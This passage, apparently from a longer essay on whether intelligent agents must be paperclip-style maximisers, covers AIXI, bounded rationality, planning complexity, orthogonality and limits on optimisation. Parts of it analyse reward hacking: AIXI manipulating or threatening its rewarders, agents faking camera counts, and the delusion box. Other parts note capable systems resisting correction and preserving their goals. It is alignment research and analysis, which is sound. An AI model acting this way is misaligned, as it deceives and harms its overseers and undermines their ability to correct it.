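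Other defenders of the coherence argument appeal to training. If developers score a delivery robot on how many parcels arrive, training will remove any habit of carrying parcels in circles, even though some utility function ranks circular journeys highest. This is a good reason to expect certain AI systems to care about results, but it depends on how people train them and would not apply to every capable agent.

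### Agents that people build to maximise

Shah argues only against the claim that any intelligent agent must have goals, not against the separate claim that people are likely to build agents with goals. A designer could write a program that estimates the expected number of paperclips for each action and picks the action with the highest estimate. Such an agent would maximise because it was designed to, whether or not others could have exploited it if it didn't.

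Most AI agents don't come about this way. Levine notes that reinforcement learning, the main method of training them, scores their actions with a numerical reward and so includes an explicit objective. But the trained agent often doesn't adopt that reward as its goal, especially in situations unlike its training. Experiments are needed to find out whether trained systems have coherent preferences.

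Tarsney is sceptical of the coherence argument but still assumes expected-utility maximisation in his study of whether AI agents would seek power. He treats it as a substantive assumption about what instrumental rationality involves, one that is standard in the field and compatible with any ranking of final outcomes. Bales would use expected-utility maximisation alongside other models, including game theory and looser ideas of goal-directedness. He suspects that whether an AI fits the exact formula may matter less than whether it pursues goals competently and which goals it pursues.

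## Maximisation with unlimited computing power

An agent that maximises expected utility has to start with some beliefs, and the axioms allow almost any. It also has to compare its policies, and there may be far too many to compare. In 2000, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced an agent called AIXI. He dealt with the first problem by specifying the agent's starting beliefs, and set the second aside by giving it unlimited computing power. AIXI shows what a maximiser would have to calculate if it knew nothing about its world in advance.

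AIXI interacts with its environment in cycles. In each cycle it takes an action and receives a *percept*, which consists of an observation, such as a camera image, and a number called the reward. The *history* is the full record of actions and percepts. AIXI tries to maximise its total reward over its lifetime, not just its reward in the next cycle. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) gives the example of an agent that receives a reward of 1 whenever it wins a game of chess. If the agent maximised only its next reward, it would play very badly, because most moves bring no reward.

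### Planning in a known environment

An agent that knows how likely each percept is after any history and action can find its best action by working backwards from the last cycle of its life. For every history that could come before its last action, it calculates the expected reward of each action and keeps the highest value. It then averages these values over the percepts it might receive in the previous cycle, picks the best action for that cycle, and repeats this until it reaches the present.

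So the agent alternates between maximising over actions and averaging over percepts. The order matters because the agent will have seen each percept before it chooses its next action. This is why the agent with two machines expected more paperclips when it could test the new one before choosing.

### Beliefs about every computable environment

AIXI is designed for an unknown environment, so it considers every environment that a computer program could simulate. Each program takes in the agent's actions and outputs percepts. A program of ℓ bits gets a weight of 2^−ℓ, so simpler environments count for more. This weighting is the *universal prior*, which AIXI adapts from a prediction method Ray Solomonoff published in 1964.

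The whole agent fits into one line, which Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, writes in essentially this form:

aₖ = argmax(aₖ) Σ(oₖrₖ) … max(aₘ) Σ(oₘrₘ) [rₖ + … + rₘ] × Σ(q) 2^−ℓ(q)

The last sum covers every program q for which U(q, a₁…aₘ) = o₁r₁…oₘrₘ. The symbols mean the following:

- k is the current cycle and m is the last cycle of the agent's life.
- aₖ, oₖ and rₖ are the action, observation and reward in cycle k.
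- Each "max" picks the best action in a cycle, and each Σ before the square brackets adds up the results over all possible percepts. "Argmax" returns the best action itself, not its value.
- rₖ + … + rₘ is the total reward from now on.
- U is a *universal Turing machine*, an idealised computer that can run any program, and ℓ(q) is the length of program q.

The last sum is the total weight of all programs that would produce a given series of percepts in response to the agent's actions. Part of that series has already happened, so the sum excludes any program that would have produced different percepts. AIXI learns by this elimination, which is standard conditionalisation because the remaining programs keep their relative weights.

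Suppose a machine has worked 100 times in a row and only two programs fit the record. The machine always works under the first program, which is 50 bits long, but works 100 times and then jams for good under the second, which is 53 bits long. The shorter program has eight times the weight of the longer one, so AIXI assigns a probability of 8/9 to the machine working next time. If the machine jams, AIXI rules out the shorter program and concludes that the machine has jammed for good. In a realistic case, infinitely many programs would still fit the record.

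Every program here is deterministic, but AIXI can still model chance. A fair coin, for instance, is equivalent to a mixture of programs that each produce a different sequence of heads and tails.

### From rewards to paperclips

AIXI's goal is to receive rewards, so it is not yet a paperclip maximiser. If people rewarded it for making paperclips, it might find it easier to manipulate or threaten them instead, as Hutter noted in 2003. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) replaces the sum of rewards with a utility function that gives each possible history a number, so the percepts need not include rewards. For example, the utility could be the number of paperclips that the agent's camera shows, though this is not the same as the number in the world.

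Wyeth and Hutter require the utility function to be *continuous*, which means that a long enough beginning of a history determines the utility of the whole history as closely as we like. More exactly, among all histories that share their first *n* cycles with a given history, the highest and lowest utilities must both approach the utility of that history as *n* grows.

Suppose the agent sees at most one new clip per cycle, and a clip in cycle *t* adds 2^−*t* to its utility. After ten cycles, all later clips together can add at most 2^−10, or about 0.001, and this limit halves with each further cycle, so the utility function is continuous. If every clip counted equally and the history never ended, the function would not be continuous, because later cycles could add any number of clips. The standard paperclip maximiser does not discount the future, so the theorem covers it only if its history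 ends at a fixed cycle.

Continuity guarantees that some policy is optimal. Without it, every policy might be worse than some other. The proof relies on the agent having finitely many possible actions and percepts. Take a sequence of policies whose expected utilities approach the highest level that any policy can approach. There are only finitely many ways to act in the first cycle, so infinitely many of these policies act the same way in it. Among those, infinitely many also act the same way in the second cycle, and so on. Together, these shared choices define a single policy. By continuity, choices in the distant future hardly affect utility, so this policy's expected utility reaches that highest level.

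### When the probabilities do not add up to one

Some programs get stuck in a loop and never produce the next percept. No algorithm can identify all such programs, so AIXI can't leave them out. As a result, the probabilities it gives to the possible next percepts can add up to less than one.

The missing probability is usually interpreted as the agent's chance of dying, so the agent needs a utility for histories that stop early. Wyeth and Hutter suggest that we could instead treat it as the agent's ignorance about how to divide the missing probability among the ways the history might continue. They explore a cautious rule under which the agent assumes the worst possible continuation.

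The choice of reading can change what the agent does. In one of their examples, retold here with paperclips, a machine has a slow setting that makes one clip per cycle and a fast setting that makes two. Each time the agent uses the fast setting, there is a 50 per cent chance that the percepts stop before the clips appear. A clip is worth 1/2 in the first cycle, 1/4 in the second, and so on, so always using the slow setting is worth 1. If the missing probability means death, always using the fast setting is worth only 2/3. If it means ignorance, the worst continuation still brings one clip per cycle, which adds another 2/3. The total is then 4/3, so the agent prefers the fast setting.

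The two readings agree for ordinary AIXI if rewards are never negative and can be zero, because the worst continuation is then to receive no reward for ever, which is as bad as death. Wyeth and Hutter prove that, on the cautious reading, a program can approach the value of the best policy from below if a program can also approach the utility function from below. Such a program produces rising estimates that converge on the right number, without showing how close they are. On the death reading, it may be impossible to approach the value of the best policy in this way when some rewards are negative.

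Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that missing probability matches a real chance of death, and they concede that ignorance alone does not justify pessimism. A third option is to ignore the programs that have stopped and scale up the other probabilities to add up to one.

### The cost of the calculation

No real computer could handle even a single known environment. With 10 actions and 10 percepts, there are 100 combinations in each cycle, so a life of 20 cycles has 100^20 = 10^40 possible histories. A computer that checked a billion billion histories per second would take more than 20,000 times the present age of the universe. Hutter imagines a far larger agent, with a video camera for input and a screen for output. It would have around 2^65,536 combinations per cycle and a life of billions of cycles, so it would almost never see the same percept twice.

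No computer, however fast, could do this exactly for all the programs AIXI has to consider. *Computable Variants of AIXI which are More Powerful than AIXItl* (Katayama, 2019) lists three obstacles: there are infinitely many programs, programs can run for ever, and the calculation uses real numbers, which can have infinitely many digits.

A less demanding standard is *limit computability*. A limit-computable agent has a program that keeps revising its answer and eventually gets it right, although nobody can tell when that has happened. In *On the Computability of AIXI*, Leike and Hutter (2015) argue that any model of a perfect agent should meet this standard, since otherwise it could not guide practical research. They prove that AIXI fails to meet it under Hutter's earlier definition for an infinite lifetime.

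One reason is that two actions may be exactly equally good. The program can keep improving its estimates of their values without ever establishing that they are equal, so it might switch between them for ever. Leike and Hutter avoid this by accepting any action whose value is within a small margin of the best. The other reason is that the original definition of an action's value assumes that the agent survives for ever. They replace it with one that adds up the rewards cycle by cycle. With both changes, the agent is limit computable.

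Hutter's own computable version is AIXI*tl*, which limits programs to a length of *l* bits and a running time of *t* steps per cycle. Each program is a candidate policy that outputs an action and an estimate of the reward it will get in every cycle. AIXI*tl* considers only programs for which it has found a proof that their estimates are never too high, and it takes the action with the highest estimate. Hutter proves that, when policies are compared by these guaranteed rewards, AIXI*tl* does at least as well as any program within the limits that has a short enough proof.

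The computing time per cycle is proportional to 2^*l* × *t*. If *l* is only 100 bits, about twelve letters of text, there are more than 10^30 programs to run in every cycle. Searching for the proofs beforehand takes even longer. AIXI*tl* can also miss a program that acts well but can't prove how well it will do, and it may switch programs halfway through a task, as if one chess player had to take over another's game.

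Katayama avoids endless loops by allowing only environments written in languages whose programs always finish. He needs no limit on program length, because exact real arithmetic can sum the contributions of infinitely many programs to any precision. He also adds random digits to the programs' weights, so that exact ties between actions have probability zero. The agent can therefore calculate its choices exactly with probability one, though this does not make it practical.

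### A bad prior

Unlimited computing power does not guarantee good beliefs. AIXI's prior depends on the universal machine U, because a program that is short on one machine may be long on another. The choice of machine hardly matters for prediction, because any universal machine can simulate any other with a translation program of fixed length. Changing the machine therefore adds at most a constant number of mistakes when the agent is predicting a deterministic series of bits. A predictor sees the next bit whatever it guessed and can learn from a mistake, whereas AIXI sees only the results of the actions it takes.

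Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, use this difference to construct a *dogmatic prior*. They start with any policy that a program could follow, such as always running the old machine, and imagine an environment that behaves as AIXI would otherwise expect while the agent follows the policy, but never rewards it again once it does anything else. On a suitably chosen universal machine, this environment gets most of the weight.

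Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1, and AIXI assigns 99 per cent probability to the punishing environment and 1 per cent to its ordinary view of the world. On the ordinary view, the old machine is worth 0.1 and a new one 0.9. Building the new machine is worth only 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.009, while running the old one is still worth 0.1, because the punishing environment allows it. AIXI therefore keeps the old machine. It never discovers its mistake, because both views make the same predictions until it tries something else. It would abandon the policy only if it expected almost no reward from continuing.

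Requiring the universal machine to be close to a standard one, so that each can simulate the other with a short program, might not rule out such priors. In this example, the strange machine needs only about seven extra bits to run programs written for the ordinary machine. The program that simulates the strange machine on the ordinary one is longer because it has to describe the policy, but it could still be short if the policy is simple. The requirement also leaves open which machine should be the standard.

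These results undermine several claims that AIXI is the best possible agent. One is that no other agent does at least as well in every computable environment and better in some. Leike and Hutter show that this is true of *every* policy, because for each policy there is an environment that rewards it and punishes the alternatives. Another claim is that AIXI gets the highest possible score on the Legg–Hutter measure of intelligence, which averages an agent's rewards over all computable environments, giving simpler ones more weight. This measure also depends on a universal machine, and if AIXI uses a different one, its score can be almost as low as possible. Jan Leike's *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) adds a prior that stops AIXI*tl* from taking any actions.

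In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), including Hutter, still treat AIXI as the theoretical upper limit of machine intelligence. They claim only that no agent has a higher expected reward than AIXI when we average over environments using the universal prior, though others may do better in a particular environment. This is true by definition, so it gives no reason to trust the prior. They acknowledge that the choice of universal machine may matter in practice, and suggest collecting as much data as possible from interesting sources.

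Genewein and colleagues also write that AIXI automatically balances exploring with using what it already knows, because it explores whenever it expects the information to increase its total reward. This balance is right according to AIXI's own beliefs, but an agent with a dogmatic prior expects exploration to be disastrous and so never explores.

In *A Model-Free Universal AI*, Kim and Lee (2026) describe an agent, AIQI, that predicts the future reward of each action without modelling the environment, and sometimes acts at random. They prove that its expected rewards eventually stay within any chosen margin of the best available, provided that the predictors it starts with include a correct one. No agent that always does the same thing after the same history, including AIXI, can meet this standard for margins below a quarter of the maximum reward. However, the standard compares an agent only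 with what is still possible from its current situation, so an agent that has fallen into a trap while exploring can still meet it by doing as well as the trap allows.

### From unlimited agents to arbitrary goals

Armstrong uses AIXI to defend the orthogonality thesis. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. We can pair any measurable goal with a signal that rewards the agent for achieving it.
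2. AIXI pursues whatever signal we give it, and does so better than any other agent.
3. So an agent with unlimited computing power could pursue any measurable goal extremely well.
4. Such an agent could design the most effective agent for its goal that could exist in our world.
5. So there could be a highly intelligent real-world agent with that goal.

The dogmatic prior casts doubt on the second step, since AIXI may do very badly with such a prior. But it doesn't support the view that paperclips in particular are an unsuitable goal for an intelligent agent. In Wyeth and Hutter's version, the beliefs and the utility function are separate parts of the formula. We can replace a function that counts cured patients with one that counts clips and leave the prior, the updating and the planning unchanged. This version allows any continuous utility function over histories, and a prior that leads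 to accurate predictions about steel will do so whatever the agent's goal is.

The fourth and fifth steps are weaker. Armstrong says that if the unlimited designer can succeed, then the agent it designs can exist. This is true, but someone who thinks that no efficient agent could have the goal will expect the designer to fail. A second problem is that the designer wants the agent that *produces* the most paperclips, and that agent need not *value* them. On limited hardware, the best producer might value curiosity or its own survival and make paperclips while pursuing those goals.

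We also can't use AIXI to learn whether a strange goal makes an agent less efficient, because efficiency doesn't matter when computing power is unlimited. Heylighen's objection to orthogonality was that real minds need values to filter out what is irrelevant. AIXI considers everything and needs no filter, so it doesn't refute his objection. Armstrong himself notes that the thesis is trivial for an AI with a separate utility function that its designers can replace, and that humans and neural networks are not built this way.

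AIXI also cannot accurately represent itself as part of the world, because it considers only computable environments and is not itself computable. Genewein and colleagues report that Meulemans and colleagues extended the theory in 2025 to agents that are part of their environment and share it with others like them. But the original AIXI never examines its own goal, so it is not a counterexample to Müller and Cannon's suggestion that an agent able to reflect on a terrible goal might give it up.

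## Maximisation with limited computing power

Real agents have to act before they finish calculating. Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, describe a chess program that always finds the right move but may take 10^50 times too long. They call this *calculative rationality*, because the program eventually returns the choice that was best when it started calculating. A paperclip maximiser of this kind could take so long to compare its two machines that its wire would rust away before it chose one.

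The LessWrong definition of a bounded maximiser doesn't help much here because it doesn't specify which actions the agent evaluates or how long it spends on them. Those choices affect how many paperclips the agent makes, since a factory may stand idle while the agent thinks.

### When to stop thinking

The economist Herbert Simon proposed *satisficing*, in which an agent considers options until it finds one that reaches a preset *aspiration level*, then takes it. Suppose an agent thinks up production plans one at a time, and each plan is equally likely to yield any number of clips from 0 to 2,000. A satisficer might accept the first plan that yields at least 1,800.

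Satisficing can be a way of maximising. Suppose that working out another plan reduces production by 10 clips, and that the best plan so far yields *x*. The next plan is better with probability (2,000 − *x*) / 2,000, and when it is better, it adds (2,000 − *x*) / 2 clips on average. The expected gain from one more plan is therefore (2,000 − *x*)² / 4,000. This equals 10 when *x* is 1,800, so the agent should keep looking while its best plan yields less than 1,800 and stop once it has a plan that yields more. A satisficer with an aspiration level of 1,800 gets the most clips on average, after subtracting the production lost to searching. If working out each plan reduced production by 40 clips, the right level would be 1,600.

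Economists have calculated the best aspiration levels for certain problems. But Russell and Subramanian point out that Simon's approach left the rest of the agent's design fixed, and that there may be better ways to find a plan than considering plans one by one.

A more general idea is the *value of computation*, which Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald introduced in 1991. *Learning to select computations* (2017) defines it as the expected improvement in the agent's decision if it does a computation and then continues in the best way, minus a penalty for all the computing involved. When no computation has a positive value, the agent should stop thinking and act.

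Suppose an agent has one day to run its factory and can choose between two layouts. Layout A will make 10,000 clips. The agent has not worked out layout B's output, but thinks 12,000 and 7,000 clips are equally likely, which averages 9,500. If it had to choose now, it would use A. It could calculate B's output in an hour, but the delay would reduce production by 400 clips whichever layout it then used.

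Value of calculating = (0.5 × 12,000 + 0.5 × 10,000) − 10,000 − 400 = 600

So the agent should do the calculation. If the two possibilities for B were instead 10,400 and 8,600, the average would still be 9,500, but the calculation would be worth less, because B would be at best only slightly better than A.

Value of calculating = (0.5 × 10,400 + 0.5 × 10,000) − 10,000 − 400 = −200

The agent should use A immediately, even though B has a 50% chance of being better. Deciding whether to calculate further is similar to deciding whether to test a machine, except that the agent would only be working out what follows from things it already knows.

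### Deciding how long to decide

The agent had to estimate the yields and their probabilities to find out that the calculation was worth 600 clips, and making that estimate also takes time. It could first ask whether the estimate was worth making, then whether *that* question was worth asking, and so on without end. The statistician I. J. Good said in 1971 that a rational agent should maximise expected utility "taking into account deliberation costs", but working out the best amount of deliberation is often harder than the original decision.

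*Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (2018) notes that an agent that already reasons well may do worse by choosing its computations perfectly than by not choosing them at all, because it uses more computation to reach the same answer. Spending a little computation on the choice can be better than either extreme. One common compromise is to look only one computation ahead.

This compromise can make an agent skip a worthwhile calculation. Suppose the hour's calculation about layout B comes in two halves, each of which means making 200 fewer clips, and the first half reveals nothing until the agent has done the second. A short-sighted agent values the first half at −200 clips and never starts, so it misses the expected gain of 600.

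Russell and Subramanian avoid the regress by asking which *program* the agent should run, instead of which action or computation it should choose. An agent is *bounded optimal* if no other program that its machine can run would do better in its environment:

best program = the program *l*, among all those that machine *M* can run, with the highest expected utility when *M* runs *l* in environment *E*

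The time a program spends thinking is already part of this comparison, because a slow program leaves the factory idle and makes fewer clips. The best program might use a crude rule for when to stop thinking, without checking whether the rule is good. It doesn't need to check, because it only has to do better than the other programs.

However, someone still has to find this program. Russell and Subramanian do so for a simple class of machines, including a model of an automated mail-sorting facility. The search would be enormous for an agent that runs a factory, although a designer could do it in advance so that it doesn't delay production. Bounded optimality therefore seems more useful as a standard for judging agents than as a method of building them. This standard also excludes the agent that only ever evaluates one option, unless its machine can't run a better program.

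### Uncertainty about mathematics

The agent with two layouts gave B an even chance of making 12,000 clips, although B's yield may follow from facts the agent already had about the machines. If it does, standard probability theory rules out the even chance. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues explain why in *Logical Induction* (2016), using the 87,653rd digit of pi as an example. If the digit is a 7, that fact follows from 1 + 1 = 2, as every mathematical truth does. A claim must be at least as probable as anything it follows from, so a perfectly coherent agent is as sure that the digit is a 7 as it is that 1 + 1 = 2.

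The money-pump and expected-utility arguments usually assume this kind of perfect knowledge. An agent with limited time has *logical uncertainty*, which it can reduce by thinking alone, unlike uncertainty about how a coin landed.

Garrabrant and colleagues describe an algorithm that gives every statement in a formal language a probability and keeps revising it as a slow process proves one theorem after another. They treat each statement as a share that pays $1 if true and nothing otherwise, and the probability as the share's price. Traders buy and sell these shares. A trader's strategy runs in polynomial time if the number of steps it takes grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. The algorithm is a *logical inductor* if no trader with such a strategy, who can lose only a limited amount, can make unlimited profits at these prices.

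Suppose the price of "this digit of pi is a 7" stayed at 30 cents for digit after digit. A trader could sell one share for each digit and would pay out a dollar about one time in ten. The average profit would be 20 cents a share, and the total would grow without limit. A logical inductor's price must therefore approach 10 cents, as long as there is no quick way to predict the digits. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) gives the general argument that if the prices ignored a pattern that an efficient method could find, a trader could use that method to exploit them.

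This condition guarantees that the probabilities become fully consistent in the limit and that they reflect many patterns long before the agent could prove each case. For instance, if a machine's control program only ever outputs speeds within a safe range, a logical inductor learns to expect this without running the program every time. It also learns what its own probabilities are and to trust its future beliefs more than its present ones. Levine suggests that an agent facing an unfamiliar program could use these probabilities to judge whether the program will cooperate before finding a proof either way.

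The algorithm uses its resources inefficiently. Its guarantees hold only in the long run, and the bounds on how long that takes are poor. An agent deciding about tomorrow's production could run it correctly and still have useless beliefs tomorrow. Garrabrant and colleagues also stress that the algorithm doesn't make decisions or "think about what to think about", so an agent would still need some way to choose which computations to run.

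### How hard planning is

Even an agent that knows exactly how its world works may be unable to compute a good plan. If it can always see the complete state of the world, it can compute one by working backwards from its last decision. Dobson, Jog and Shiu (2026), in *Quasipolynomial-Time Planning for Decodable POMDPs*, put the time this takes at about K^4 computational steps when there are at most K states, K actions and K decisions to make.

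But K can be huge. A factory with 300 switches has 2^300 possible states, or about 10^90. According to *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (2011), when the agent has a compact description of the switches instead of a list of states, the time needed can grow exponentially with the number of switches.

Planning is harder still when part of the state is hidden, as in a *partially observable Markov decision process* (POMDP). Suppose an agent can see whether its machine made a good or a bad clip each day, but can't see how worn the gears are. Each clip is only weak evidence about the gears, so the best action may depend on everything that has happened so far. With two actions and two observations a day, there are about 10^18 possible histories after 30 days. Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi (2022) write in *Planning in Observable POMDPs in Quasipolynomial Time* that, under standard assumptions, even a nearly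 optimal policy may be too long to write down.

Most claims that planning is hard depend on unproved assumptions. The best-known open question is whether P equals NP, which asks whether every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, includes all of NP.

| Planning problem | What researchers have shown | What the hardness depends on |
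|---|---|---|
| Everything visible, states listed one by one | Polynomial time is enough | No hardness claim |
| World described compactly by its features | PSPACE-complete | P differs from PSPACE (unproved) |
| Hidden state, best rule that uses only the latest observation | NP-hard | P differs from NP (unproved) |
| Hidden state, fixed number of steps, nearly optimal policy | PSPACE-hard | P differs from PSPACE (unproved) |
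| Hidden state, no last step, later rewards discounted: can any policy reach a given value? | Undecidable, so no program can answer every case | Nothing |
| Hidden state, informative observations | Faster than exponential, but not polynomial | The Exponential Time Hypothesis (false) |

The last row changed recently. The Exponential Time Hypothesis was that, for some number *c* above zero, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(*cn*) steps for *n* variables. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether a logical formula built from groups of three variables can be true. In October 2026, the AI company OpenAI published an algorithm that beats this limit, as Lance Fortnow explains in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026). Its rival Anthropic also refuted the hypothesis, in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026).

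P versus NP was still open on 3 December, when Fortnow wrote Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026). The PSPACE results rest on a weaker assumption, that P differs from PSPACE. This must be true if P differs from NP, but it could also be true if P equals NP, so planning could still be hard in that case.

The hypothesis mattered for agents with reasonably good sensors. Golowich and colleagues found an algorithm for such agents that runs in *quasipolynomial* time, roughly K^(log K). For K = 1,000, that is about 10^30 steps, compared with about 10^301 for an algorithm that needs 2^K.

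Dobson and colleagues extend this to any problem in which the agent can guess the hidden state from the latest observation with at least some fixed chance of being right, whatever the state is. If that chance is one half, the probability of 20 wrong guesses in a row is about one in a million. At least one of the last 20 guesses was therefore almost certainly right, and anything before it no longer matters. The agent doesn't know which guess was right, but it can keep track of the probabilities.

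Golowich and colleagues also proved that if the Exponential Time Hypothesis is true, no polynomial-time algorithm exists for agents with such sensors. Since the hypothesis is false, that proof no longer rules out a faster planner. But Fortnow points out that a result can be true even if an assumption in its proof is false. Judging from the form of the bound, a polynomial-time planner would still seem to solve many 3-SAT problems in around 2^√*n* steps. That is far fewer than the new algorithm needs, so such a planner would be a great surprise.

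The refutation will not help anyone plan in practice either. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm tries every possibility unless the formula has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses, too many for any computer to store.

These results concern the worst case, and real problems often have a structure that makes them easier. Fortnow remarks in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that we are running out of real-world problems that would still need P to equal NP. The results also apply to planning for any goal, so they give no reason to think that a paperclip maximiser would plan less well than an agent that wants to cure diseases.

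### As tractable as the goal

According to the strong orthogonality thesis, having an odd goal does not in itself make an agent less efficient. In Arbital's words, "Goal-directed agents are as tractable as their goals." If so, the only difficulty in being a paperclip maximiser is working out how to get paperclips.

Some goals are hopeless by this standard. SHA-512 is a function that scrambles any data into a string of 512 bits, and nobody knows a practical way to find data that produces a chosen string. Arbital describes an agent that wants the SHA-512 result for a complete description of the universe to be zero as often as possible. We couldn't achieve this even if aliens offered us a fortune, and neither could the agent. Paperclips are different because we know many ways to make them.

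The thesis could become true by definition if we counted every problem a maximiser runs into as part of the difficulty of its goal. Arbital therefore counts only the difficulty of finding actions that bring about the goal in the outside world, so if it turned out to be unusually hard for an agent to *keep* wanting paperclips, the thesis would be false.

One objection is that agents that value resources for their own sake would be better at acquiring them than agents that want them for paperclips. Competition would then leave only the first sort. Yudkowsky replies in Arbital's *Instrumental goals are almost-equally as tractable as terminal goals* with a chain of subgoals, which includes these steps:

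- Final goal: as many paperclips as possible, for as long as possible.
- W1: get control of matter.
- W2: explore the universe to find matter.
- W3: build interstellar probes.
- W10: gather the materials for a probe in one place.
- W20: lay the next 20 sets of rails for the cart that carries titanium.
- W25: move the left controller upwards.

The agent must carry out each step without spoiling the ones above it. For example, it must not make rails out of the titanium it needs for probes. An agent that only wanted to hoard matter would start at W1 and need nearly all the same steps and checks. Putting paperclips at the top adds one more check, while most of the thinking goes into how to build probes and factories.

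The agent can also mostly ignore paperclips and other distant goals while it lays rails, unless an option could have very large effects, such as building a superintelligence whose only goal is to lay track. Yudkowsky compares this to chess, where the best programs look for the move most likely to win, rather than having one part protect the queen and another control the centre, whatever the consequences.

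This is a good argument that planning for paperclips takes little more computation than planning for resources. It is less informative about how hard it is to keep a large system devoted to paperclips. A commenter on Arbital's main entry makes the related point that an agent may try to preserve its goal, but this doesn't show that it can become arbitrarily powerful while doing so.

### Christiano's objections

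Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, raised doubts about efficiency in the comments on the same entry and was surprised that Yudkowsky was 99 per cent confident in the thesis. Yudkowsky asked whether it would be enough for a paperclip maximiser to be 95 per cent as cognitively efficient as any other agent with the same resources, and about equally advanced in technology. Christiano meant a stricter standard, under which the maximiser's relative efficiency approaches 100 per cent as agents become more sophisticated. He thought 99 per cent confidence was too high even if 50 per cent efficiency were enough, though he would then call the thesis "very likely".

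He suggests several ways it might fail. A powerful agent may contain many internal processes, some of which are good at spreading themselves. If the agent wants paperclips, it may have to work constantly to stop those processes from taking over. An agent that only wants to expand its influence could avoid that work by letting competitive pressure change its character.

Christiano also thinks that some useful algorithms may be naturally suited to optimising what an agent senses, and that redirecting them towards things outside the agent might use up a constant fraction of its resources. For a paperclip maximiser, this would be the extra work of maximising paperclips instead of the readings on a paperclip counter.

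Christiano also suggests that no part of an agent may be able to do useful work unless its behaviour already reflects the goal to some extent. A complicated goal would then take up room at every level of the system. An agent could instead store a pointer to its goal, such as "whatever is written in that envelope", but even a pointer might take more room than the simplest goals. This is a bigger problem for human values than for paperclips, and he expects human values to be more likely to fail. His doubts therefore give little reason to hope that capable agents will give up paperclips for something kinder.

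Yudkowsky's discussion of subgoals contains a partial reply. If it took 5 per cent more computation to keep every part of an agent working towards the agent's goal, the agent would still do it, because parts that needed less computation but hoarded resources and never gave them back would be useless to it. This seems right about what the agent would choose, but it doesn't show that the agent could keep up with rivals that don't need the extra computation.

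Christiano estimates how much this would matter with a simple model in which two projects compete and the more productive one takes over the world. Each project's productivity varies randomly, typically by a factor of two. A project with a 5 per cent handicap still wins about 48 per cent of the time, because the random variation is much larger than the handicap. The handicap matters more if luck averages out over time. If the winner were the project with the higher average log productivity over 100 independent rounds, the handicapped project would win only about 30 per cent of the time.

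Given his other views, Christiano puts the overall loss at perhaps a few tenths of a percentage point, and calls this regrettable but far from catastrophic. He still prefers the stricter standard, because people can easily persuade themselves that a design is 10 per cent as effective as another when the true figure is 0.0001 per cent. Nobody has measured any of the losses he describes. The case for the strong thesis is therefore weaker than the case for the weak one, but paperclip maximisers with a handicap of a few per cent could still be very capable.

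### Should there be a limit on optimisation?

Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that developers should set a principled limit on how far they optimise general-purpose AI systems. Their argument concerns the training that produces an agent, not how long the agent thinks before it acts. It begins with the observation that training almost never produces a system that fully satisfies its objective. They divide the shortfall into three parts:

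- *Approximation error*: the model may be too small or simple to represent the best solution.
- *Estimation error*: the training data differ from the situations the system will meet later.
- *Optimisation error*: training stops before it finds the best model for those data.

Maier and colleagues say that none of these errors can be negative, but some of them can be. They measure all three by performance in the real world, where a model can do better because training stopped before it fit every quirk of the data. The total shortfall still can't be negative and will hardly ever be zero, so their main point holds. Developers who rewarded a system for making paperclips shouldn't expect to get an exact expected paperclip maximiser.

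The objective is also a stand-in for what the developers want, and optimising it can produce something they don't want. According to *Goodhart's law*, a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. Suppose developers choose among factory designs by how many clips a camera counts. One design in 10,000 makes no clips but causes the camera to count a million. The rest make up to 5,000 clips, which the camera counts correctly. If the developers try 100 designs, there is about a 1 per cent chance that they include a faulty one. If they try 100,000, they will almost certainly include at least one, and they will choose it because it has the highest count.

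More searching would have been harmless if the camera had never miscounted by more than a few clips. Recent mathematical results suggest that the effect of further optimisation depends on whether extreme errors in the measure are more common than extreme successes at the real goal. If they are, optimising further can make things worse. Maier and colleagues consider this a "plausible default" for general-purpose AI, because human preferences are complicated and a system can go wrong in many ways that its objective doesn't cover. They add that capable systems would tend to resist correction, and that nobody can tell in advance where optimisation becomes harmful. They conclude that developers must stop short of that point, by ending training early or restricting the size of the model.

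The paper acknowledges that the mathematical results cover only certain families of probability distributions, and the results don't show that AI systems belong to the harmful kind. Developers could still be cautious in setting the proposed limit, but if nobody can locate the point at which optimisation becomes harmful, they can't know how much of a safety margin a given limit leaves.

A highly optimised agent could still be possible even if developers should adopt such a limit. Maier and colleagues want a limit because they think training could otherwise produce very capable systems that pursue the wrong goals.

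## Goals about the world and agents that are part of it

Developers who choose factory designs by a camera's count of paperclips may accidentally pick a faulty design, but an agent whose utility is the camera's count would look for such faults. If it could hold a photograph of a million clips in front of the lens, it would expect more utility from doing that than from running its machines, even if it knew the factory was empty. Real clips matter to this agent only when making them is the best way to raise the count.

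The same is true of any utility function that depends only on what the agent senses, including AIXI's rewards. Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* describes an agent that wants its webcam to show diamonds. The agent might build a machine that takes over the webcam and feeds it pictures of diamonds, and would have no reason to make real ones.

### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, turned this worry into a formal argument. They give the agent access to a *delusion box*, a device that can replace its observations with whatever the agent chooses. Suppose that rewards run from 0 to 1, and that the agent gives the existence of such a box a probability of P. Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, sets out the argument for an agent that maximises its average reward:

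1. If the box exists, the agent can use it to get a reward of 1 every time. Using the box is therefore worth at least P.
2. Without the box, the agent gets some lower average reward *r* if the box exists, and at most 1 if it doesn't. Not using the box is therefore worth at most *r*P + (1 − P).
3. By exploring, the agent can become almost certain that the box exists.
4. When P is close enough to 1, using the box is worth more.

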